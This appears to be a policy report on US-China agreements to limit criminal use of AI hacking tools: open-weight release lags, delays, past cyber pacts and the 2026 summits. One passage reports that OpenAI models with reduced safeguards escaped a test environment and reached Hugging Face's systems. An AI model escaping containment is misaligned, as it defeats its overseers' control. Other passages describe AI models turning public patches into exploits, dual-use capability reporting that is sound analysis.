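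AISI estimated in July that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that the estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the spring's jump in ability. By December it judged that the lag had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones, though neither model completed the hardest network. A steady lag gives defenders the same time to prepare for each new level of ability, but each level is more dangerous than the last.

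### What an agreed delay would buy

Suppose an American company keeps a new model from the public but gives it to defenders, and comparable open weights normally follow 6.5 months later, the middle of Barry's range. If Washington and Beijing agreed that their companies would wait three more months before publishing such weights, defenders would have 9.5 months. The rule for any other case is:

time to prepare = the earlier of (lag + agreed delay) and (first comparable release by anyone outside the agreement)

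The agreement would have added only a month and a half if a developer in a third country published a comparable model after eight months, and nothing if that developer published within 6.5 months.

How much a three-month delay helps depends on who has to make the repairs. Between May and November 2026, maintainers of open-source software repaired about 100 flaws a month from those Anthropic had reported. At that rate, three more months would remove about 300 flaws from a backlog of nearly 4,500. The delay would help these projects little unless someone also paid for more people to write and check repairs.

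The delay could matter more to operators who can install repairs only at fixed times. Suppose a supplier has a repair ready four months after defenders get the model, and a power station stops for maintenance every six months. Without the delay, the station has 2.5 months to install the repair before the open weights appear, and a 42% chance that a maintenance stop falls within that time. The delay would extend that to 5.5 months and raise the chance to 92%.

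Companies whose software updates itself can reduce the danger from AI-written exploits by delivering repairs sooner, without waiting for governments to reach an agreement. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. For six recent releases, the model produced working exploits after Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published repairs but before users received them. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

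An agreement on future releases would also leave the existing weights in circulation, and these give developers a good starting point for stronger models. Z.ai attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2, on its page for *GLM-5.3*, to post-training, which improves a finished base model on particular tasks. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation tests with the same base model. A developer in a third country would need data, computing power and skill to do the same, but could start from a base model that is already public.

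The United States would also have to hold back its own companies. On Raschka's general measure, Amazon's Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if only Chinese companies waited three months, an American company might publish a comparable model at about the same time as they did.

### What Chinese developers do before release

Two Chinese companies have already taken precautions without an agreement between governments. In August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it finished safety tests. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance group Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models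 best at hacking.

A two-week delay would add about half a month to a lag of 6.5 months. A developer could find an alarming result and reconsider in that time, but few outside defenders could repair anything. eWeek reports that Z.ai also said it would restrict the model's most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. Z.ai can enforce that restriction on its own service, but not on copies that other people run.

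Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by trying to reduce the model's hacking ability itself. The company had noticed that this ability grew steadily with more post-training, though nobody had set out to teach it. It removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept general programming tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, on an internal test that allowed three attempts at each exploit, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks and the release version solved 81.0%.

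The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four in five tasks and outperformed its predecessor. Because so much of the ability comes from learning to program, a developer may be unable to remove most of it without making the model worse at its ordinary work. Even so, Moonshot published a comparison that few developers provide, and other companies could do the same for their own models.

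According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot also said it did not want to publish weights that were better at hacking than every existing model. It added that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's December results roughly fit that claim, since they put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with a model from June. Moonshot's stance on publishing weights hardly restricts it while Chinese models trail American ones. It would matter more if a Chinese company took the lead and had to hold back a model that nobody else could match.

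China's government proposed export controls on AI in mid-October. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exporting AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The stated reasons include the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. The draft was open for public comment in late October. If the final rules treat a general-purpose model as a restricted tool and publishing its weights as an export, Beijing could use them to delay a release.

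### Why both governments want open models

Chinese companies publish their models' weights because doing so wins them users. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that almost all Chinese models are open and that China hopes this will establish them in technology at home and abroad. China's leaders would regard American pressure to stop publishing weights as an attempt to hold back a competitor in the name of safety.

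Open weights also give China something to offer countries that fear another American cut-off like the one in June 2026. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a hedge against such a cut-off. They consider this hedge more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to politics. A Chinese promise to delay releases would make the hedge less dependable for the countries China wants to attract.

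American policy also favours open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they had "geostrategic value" and promised to "create a supportive environment" for them. As of July 2026, the United States had no restrictions on publishing model weights. Washington would find it hard to justify asking Beijing to restrict Chinese companies while encouraging American companies to publish more.

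In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The FBI's account of the autumn attacks supports his claim that attackers were using Chinese models, since those using Artex most often chose DeepSeek's. But the criminal and the spies that Anthropic caught in 2025 were using an American model. A lead also helps only if defenders use the better model to repair software, and attackers would still keep the weights they already have.

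According to AISI, open models help defenders because they cost little, their makers cannot alter or withdraw them, and defenders can host them privately, so no data goes back to the maker. Such models suit a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad, or a security firm left off a list of approved users. In AISI's tests, tasks that cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a saving also available to criminals. Moonshot argues that cheap access lets people inspect old systems that nobody has checked for years. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

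Open models have also helped defenders during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off the attack. Delaying the release of stronger models' weights would postpone these benefits as well as the harm, so the value of a delay depends on whether the defenders who need the models can get them another way.

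### Whether to negotiate over open release

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open models out of the US-China talks, except for joint work by experts from both countries on making the models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem. They would not ask China to restrict its releases, even in exchange for better chips, because China would be unlikely to agree and the demand might end the whole dialogue. They think each side should share its methods of testing models and reducing risks, then decide separately what to do.

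This approach is difficult because the technical problem may have no good solution soon. Moonshot's experiment suggests that removing dangerous material helps only a little. Until researchers find something better, a government worried about open weights can do little except delay their release, and MacCarthy and Schonander exclude delays from the agenda. Their approach could still make a delay more likely. If experts agreed on how to test a model before release, a company that saw a bad result might decide to wait, as Z.ai did.

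China Books Review's *Before parity*, written shortly before the presidents' summit of May 2026, proposes a more ambitious bargain. When a model crosses "a clearly defined capability threshold" above the current state of the art, the country where it was developed would observe a "defensive catch-up period". The United States would observe it first, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models overtook America's. Both countries would also declare a shared interest in keeping the most dangerous abilities from non-state actors.

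As written, the proposal would seldom affect open-weight models. Its threshold lies above the state of the art, and the best open-weight models are months behind. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have triggered a catch-up period, although they gave anyone access to abilities that only hosted models had offered before. To cover such models, the agreement would need a second threshold, triggered by the first open-weight model to reach a given level. The two governments would then have to agree on a test and on who would run it before the weights were released. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that a first check can be done in about a week, but a preliminary result from one exploit benchmark and one simulated network would be a weak basis for holding back a company's main product.

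Chinese defenders would also need a way to use the extra time. They benefit when American companies repair software that the whole world uses, but much of China's software is developed domestically. China Books Review therefore suggests that Anthropic's engineers test the code of selected Chinese firms with Mythos, under strict limits, in return for Chinese restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who called Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. Without that access, Chinese firms would have to rely on models like GLM-5.3, which their makers could give to defenders before publishing the weights.

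China Books Review also calls for "stronger hardware-level safeguards" without explaining what they would be. One possibility is to build limits into the chips that run AI models, but chips already sold would lack them, and Chinese chipmakers would have to adopt them too. Another possibility is to ask companies that rent out computers to check their customers. This could work for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer's memory, so most criminals would have to rent machines to run it. But the obstacle would not last, because smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites research from August 2025 that found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

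## What earlier agreements on cybercrime and AI achieved

A shared rule on identity checks, or an agreed delay in publishing model weights, would help only if both governments kept to it. Washington and Beijing have made few promises to each other about AI, but they have a longer record on hacking. Washington pressed Moscow to act against ransomware gangs in 2021, and the United Nations has since adopted a treaty on cybercrime. Behaviour can improve after an agreement for reasons unrelated to it, so each case has to be compared with what the governments would probably have done anyway.

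### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so either government could still break into a defence contractor to learn about weapons, provided it did not intend to give its own companies a commercial advantage.

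The United States first put considerable pressure on China. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign state's personnel. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to freeze hackers' assets, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, press leaks suggested he would use it against Chinese companies. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat "seemed to have worked".

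The most detailed counts of what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security firm FireEye. It examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or in support of the Chinese state, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported this as a 90% fall in two years and wrote that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

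FireEye itself was more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The Cipher Brief counts more than 60 Chinese economic espionage operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement and a handful later. It concludes that the agreement "locked in" an existing trend. If a handful means five, about two-thirds of the fall came before the agreement, but the proportional drop was larger afterwards, at nearly 80% compared with 60%. Without the agreement, the decline might have stopped at two dozen.

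These counts cover only what one firm could see, and a sceptic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor called the sample small. FireEye's monthly chart also includes intrusions still in progress, so the numbers drop when victims remove old intruders, even if new break-ins continue. Victims may take months to notice a break-in, so the counts for the latest months can be too low.

FireEye attributes the decline to several causes. Xi was centralising the army's hacking units, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for their own purposes. Public reports had exposed Chinese operations, and the US government had started to punish them. The decline began soon after the indictments, which fits the view that pressure worked, but the army reforms were under way at about the same time.

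#### Whether China kept its word

After the agreement, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigational software at an American technology company. Such software can have both military and commercial uses, so even an investigator who watched the theft could not tell whether it broke the agreement without knowing who used the files.

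By 2018 observers disagreed about whether China had complied. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. It suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement had encouraged Beijing to use hackers whose links to the state it could deny. The full article, in The Strategist, gives the example of Boyusec, a nominally private company in Guangzhou that seems to have been a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security.

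In *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, Segal cites a harsher verdict from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found China clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. Much of the industrial spying had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more selective and more skilled. Segal argues that economic damage is a better measure than the number of attacks. If five thefts worth $20 million each replaced fifty worth $2 million each, the number of thefts would fall by 90% but the damage would stay the same.

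The American government could not agree on whether China had complied either. Mitchell (2018) reports in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that the US Trade Representative accused China of violating the agreement, in a report that helped make the case for tariffs. The State Department said only that it was "monitoring" compliance. Because there was no agreed test of a breach, each department could reach the conclusion that suited its own policy.

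Pressure and army reform together probably produced a real but partial restraint, and the agreement probably gave Beijing a dignified way to accept it. Chinese hackers became fewer in number and less conspicuous, but the state still wanted foreign technology.

### The police dialogue that came with it

The second half of the 2015 agreement is closer to what Friedman and Mundie want, because it concerned criminals. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), each government would answer the other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, collect electronic evidence and report on the results. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. There would also be a hotline for requests that ran into problems. The document names the participating agencies, including the FBI and China's police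 and intelligence ministries.

U.S. and Chinese ministers held three rounds of talks, the first in December 2015 (Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2015). By June 2016, according to the second round's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016), officials had jointly practised responding to an incident and decided to share samples of malicious software regularly. They also chose to cooperate against child abuse images, email fraud against businesses, online gun sales and terrorists' use of technology.

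The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records that, in December of that year, the two sides planned to continue a joint status report on cybercrime cases and proposed exchanging the internet addresses behind attacks. They had also held a seminar in China on terrorists' use of technology. However, they recommended meeting once a year instead of twice.

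The summaries of the second and third rounds list many plans and meetings but no arrests or convictions. The joint status report could have shown whether requests for help led to anything, but the governments did not publish it. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed as relations worsened. The talks gave officials regular contact for about two years but left no public evidence that they reduced crime.

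### Russia and the ransomware gangs

The United States tried a more direct approach with Russia. On 7 May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down a system that carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. President Joe Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with DarkSide, the Russia-based gang behind the attack.

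In June Biden met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. He also reminded Putin that the United States could respond in kind. They agreed to have experts discuss specific cases. Less than three weeks later another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, attacked through the software company Kaseya and hit as many as 1,500 businesses. In September the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign that Moscow had acted against the gangs.

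On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided 14 suspected members of REvil at Washington's request. It seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 expensive cars. A senior American official said that one of the detained men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

The raids showed that Moscow could find such people when it wanted to. But a multinational operation had knocked REvil offline the previous October, so Moscow gave up little by arresting what remained of the gang. Russian troops were also massing on Ukraine's border, and the arrests may have been a reminder of what Washington would lose if relations broke down. Russia invaded on 24 February. In April a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel for talks on cybersecurity.

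The prosecutions narrowed to charges based mainly on payment card fraud. A Russian court jailed four of the men for up to six years in October 2024. Four more received five-year sentences in June 2025 but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody.

Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments fell from about $980 million in 2021 to $570 million in 2022, then passed $1.1 billion in 2023. The fourteen arrests are unlikely to explain much of the fall, because the war also disrupted gangs with members in both Russia and Ukraine, and sanctions made it harder for them to move money.

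### Scam centres, a common enemy pursued separately

China has more reason than Russia to pursue criminals who rob Americans, because similar groups rob Chinese people too. This is especially true of scam centres, compounds mostly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos where workers defraud people online. Many of the workers were trafficked, and Chinese crime groups run many of the compounds. The US Treasury estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in South-East Asia.

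The American and Chinese governments both pursued Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged him with running scam compounds and moved to seize about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China. By then, a Chinese cybersecurity agency had accused American state hackers of stealing the bitcoin years earlier. This left China holding the suspect and the United States holding the bitcoin while they disputed the evidence. The case does not rule out quieter cooperation against other gangs, but sharing a target was not enough to make the two governments cooperate here.

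Action by one country can also push the crime onto the other. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and usually takes a hard line on Beijing, reported in 2025 that China had acted mainly against scam centres that stole from Chinese people, and that the gangs concluded it was safer to steal from Americans. If the commission is right, a shared threat can become mainly one country's problem when the other protects its own people well.

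### The UN cybercrime convention

A global treaty should make such cooperation less dependent on relations between two governments. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, following a Russian initiative. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia first presented a draft at a meeting of security and intelligence chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016. Russia had never signed the older Budapest Convention, which its representatives thought infringed on Russian sovereignty. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest Convention, including the United States but not China.

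The UN convention gives police in one country a legal way to ask another to freeze criminals' money, preserve electronic evidence or monitor a suspect's internet traffic. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports the first signatures in Hanoi in October 2025. The first signatories included China, Russia, Britain, the European Union, Iran and North Korea. Canada, Germany, India and Indonesia followed in 2026. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) puts the total at 96 by 4 December. The United States has not signed. At the time of the ceremony, the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty", according to SC Media.

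Signing the convention does not oblige a country to answer requests for evidence. The convention takes effect 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it. Thirteen months after the Hanoi ceremony, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have done so, although the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected after the ceremony that 40 ratifications "should not take long". Russia plans to put the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

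Even the three countries that have ratified the convention attached conditions, which are reproduced in Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. All three rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan will treat interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. Vietnam says it will apply the convention on the basis of cooperation agreements with other states and the principle of reciprocity, so a country on bad terms with Vietnam may get little more help than before.

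#### The human-rights objections

Opponents of the treaty say it extends police powers across borders without equally firm limits. Countries can request electronic evidence for any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involves hacking. A government that punishes criticism with such a sentence could ask a foreign country for its critics' messages. The treaty lets a country refuse a request that amounts to political persecution, but critics are protected only if the country holding their data chooses to refuse. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the United States wants judges to review how police use their powers, and may not ratify the treaty until signatories put meaningful legal protections in place.

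China and Russia already want to widen the treaty through an additional protocol, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). China would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. It would also extend liability to firms that provided technical support or payment services and should have known that criminals were using them. Russia would cover extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, and add a clause for other harmful acts that the treaty does not name.

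The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds offences. Such a gap is hard to find for AI-assisted hacking. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's wording does not depend on the technology, so a break-in is a crime whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. China's proposed AI offence concerns false information, and American and Chinese law differ so much on that subject that police cooperation would be unlikely.

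The convention is not yet in force, so it has not had a chance to change anyone's behaviour. It may eventually help Chinese police work with British or Indian police, but it cannot oblige Chinese police to answer FBI requests while the United States stays out.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial meetings had helped prepare for them, including a series described by Tech Policy Press that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the American delegation in Geneva consisted of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved towards politics and trade.

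Better-matched delegations might have helped, but the mismatch also reflected what each side wanted. China used the meeting to protest American restrictions on its AI industry, a complaint that engineers could not have settled. The governments did not hold a second round, and according to the newsletter aisafetychina, they did not formally discuss AI risks again before 2026.

The newsletter nevertheless credits the Geneva talks with leading Biden and Xi to affirm, at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this as two parallel declarations. Neither government made its restraint depend on the other's, and they negotiated only when and how to announce the declarations.

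This made the statement easy to reach. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that an agreement whose breaches nobody can detect constrains the side that keeps it and gives an edge to the side that cheats. A government that would keep humans in control anyway doesn't face that risk. But for the same reason, the statement probably changed little. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and nobody outside the two governments can check whether either has altered a weapons system because of the Lima statement. The statement also doesn't settle how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a leader relies on when making the decision.

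### Which conditions seem to matter

People who study these cases tend to recommend agreements that have a narrow subject, a credible threat and named contacts, and that target criminals neither government wants to protect. The table compares the cases on all four points.

| Case | Narrow subject | Credible threat | Named contacts | Criminals neither state protects | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
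| 2015 promise on commercial theft | Yes | Indictments and possible sanctions | Yes | No, the hackers included army units | Large fall in detected intrusions, cause disputed |
| 2015 police dialogue | No, many kinds of crime | Little | Yes | Mostly | Exercises and exchanges, no published effect on crime |
| 2021 ransomware talks | Yes | American retaliation | Yes | No, Russia had tolerated the gangs | 14 raids, no lasting cooperation |
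| Pursuit of Chen Zhi | Yes | None between the two | Unclear | Apparently | Action by each country separately |
| UN convention | No | None | Planned | Varies by country | Not in force |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | No | None | Poorly matched | Not about criminals | No second round |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Yes | None | Leaders | Not about criminals | No known change in practice |

A narrow subject makes agreement easier, but the nuclear statement shows that a narrow promise can still require almost nothing of anyone. The 2015 promise was precise enough for both presidents to accept, but its narrow wording also allowed Chinese hackers to continue through contractors or choose targets with some military value.

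A government visibly changed course in two cases, China after 2014 and Russia in January 2022, and both involved a threat. Two cases can't prove that threats work, and both governments had other motives. Threats are harder to make when a country wants something else from its rival. In December 2025, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, Washington paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American phone networks, because officials feared the sanctions would endanger a trade deal. Threats also make most sense against a government that shelters criminals. If Beijing is sincerely trying to catch a gang and failing, sanctions would not make it more able to do so.

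Named contacts save time once both governments want to act. The 2015 dialogue was the best organized of the cases, with ministers, agencies and a list of priority crimes, but its published record contains no solved case. The contacts with Moscow lasted only about two months after the REvil raids. Both arrangements depended on good relations and did not continue after relations worsened.

The fourth condition fits the record worst. The largest measured change came in hacking by people the Chinese state employed or directed, whom it had strong reasons to protect. The scam centres were a possible shared enemy, but governments ran separate operations against them. One explanation is that a state can control its own hackers more easily than it can stop criminal gangs. Xi could order army units to stop, and private firms such as FireEye could then check whether they had. To stop a gang, the police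 first have to find it, then persuade another country to hand over evidence or suspects, and they may discover that local officials have been taking a share of the profits.

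## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments have committed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government mentioned criminal or terrorist groups when it announced these commitments, although in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors.

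The governments published separate accounts of their meetings, known as readouts, and each chose what to include. If a commitment appears in both readouts, both governments are willing to be held to it. When only one government reports a commitment, the other may have refused it, understood it differently or thought it unimportant. The verbs also show whether the two sides agreed on something or one side only expressed a view. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that the two sides "agreed" in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. On AI, it reported only Xi's view that they "should" coordinate against safety risks.

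### Beijing in May

Bessent spoke of the protocol on 14 May, the first day of the Beijing summit. Friedman and Mundie had been urging both governments to pursue the same aim. The next day, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump which AI guardrails he and Xi had discussed. He answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and said they had discussed possibly working together on them, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Senior officials suggested that the governments were considering regular talks on AI risk, but nobody announced a schedule or a working group.

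The evidence strongly suggests that the presidents did not sign an AI safety pact at this summit, although several websites have since reported that they did. The Next Web reported at the time that the summit had closed without a signed AI framework. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. The results it lists include 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed Chinese listings for more than 400 American beef facilities. A list that detailed would very likely have included a signed AI agreement. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, likewise found few major new deals.

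The omission also means that nothing in the American text supports Bessent's protocol. The presidents may well have discussed it, since Trump confirmed that AI came up, but the White House did not claim it as a result. The Next Web cites a Time magazine account that the two sides had discussed autonomous weapons and the misuse of models only in outline. By contrast, the presidents created two new joint boards on trade and investment that week.

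### The New York talks

Before the next summit, an anonymous source told Reuters that the United States hoped to cooperate with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. According to the report, the United States had also floated asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The Jerusalem Post carried the report on 5 September as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

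This idea differed from the protocol. Bessent had talked in May about keeping models from non-state actors, whereas information-sharing would help stop people who already had them. It would also require less of the two governments, because the companies would do most of the work and could keep releasing models as before. But the companies could not report on attackers who run downloaded models.

The same source said that Washington also feared a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and that it wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create Kimi K3. Chinese officials would therefore have heard a request for help and an accusation of theft at the same talks.

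The sources expected the talks in mid-September, but a White House official replied that no AI-related meeting was planned for then. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September, and AI was on the agenda. The sources were right that talks were coming and only slightly wrong about the date, which makes the rest of their account somewhat more credible. However, the report of a proposal that companies police themselves still comes from only one unnamed person.

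Official accounts of the New York meeting contain very little about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade, apart from its headline and one sentence about AI at the end. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Stan (2026) gives the most specific detail in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reporting that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

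Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, so it was not their first overall. The ministry also said follow-up work would go through the trade mechanism.

That arrangement has an advantage over Geneva, since the trade negotiators were already meeting regularly and had their presidents' attention. It also means that quarrels over tariffs and chips could disrupt the AI talks. Reuters' sources had mentioned Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's technology and AI policy, as a possible alternative to He. The only other official China Daily names is Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. The 2015 cybercrime dialogue included police agencies, and the 2026 talks will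 need them too if the talks are to help catch attackers.

### The two September texts

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results late on the last evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The news article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, each only three sentences long.

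| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

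The passages are so similar that negotiators probably settled the wording together. However, a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. China's foreign ministry did not include this among its eight results and wrote "AI" throughout, and Xinhua used "AI" again in its account of the November summit. The name has no practical effect, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when one government reports what both leaders agreed.

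The wording the two texts share commits the governments to very little. They can "exchange views" without changing any policy, and neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), analysts valued the summit mainly for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so it was still unsigned.

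Officials on both sides soon explained their positions on the dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing thus presented the talks partly as a way to develop the technology, while Washington promised that they would not restrain its companies.

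### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to report serious incidents and said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

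An exchange on testing could help limit criminal access if it led companies to delay dangerous releases, but Bessent did not make that connection in the remarks Reuters quoted. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

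On 16 November, three days before the summit, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

Trump then told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". The quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That article converts dollar figures into yen, which suggests it draws on a Japanese report, so Trump's exact words may have changed in translation. The headline also goes further than the quotations, because thinking guardrails would be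 good is not the same as agreeing on any, particularly if the two leaders have not discussed what the guardrails would be.

The next day Bessent announced a result that sounded firmer, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview, AsiaOne reported, he limited this to "major" military actions and operations. A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Even the narrower rule would extend the 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

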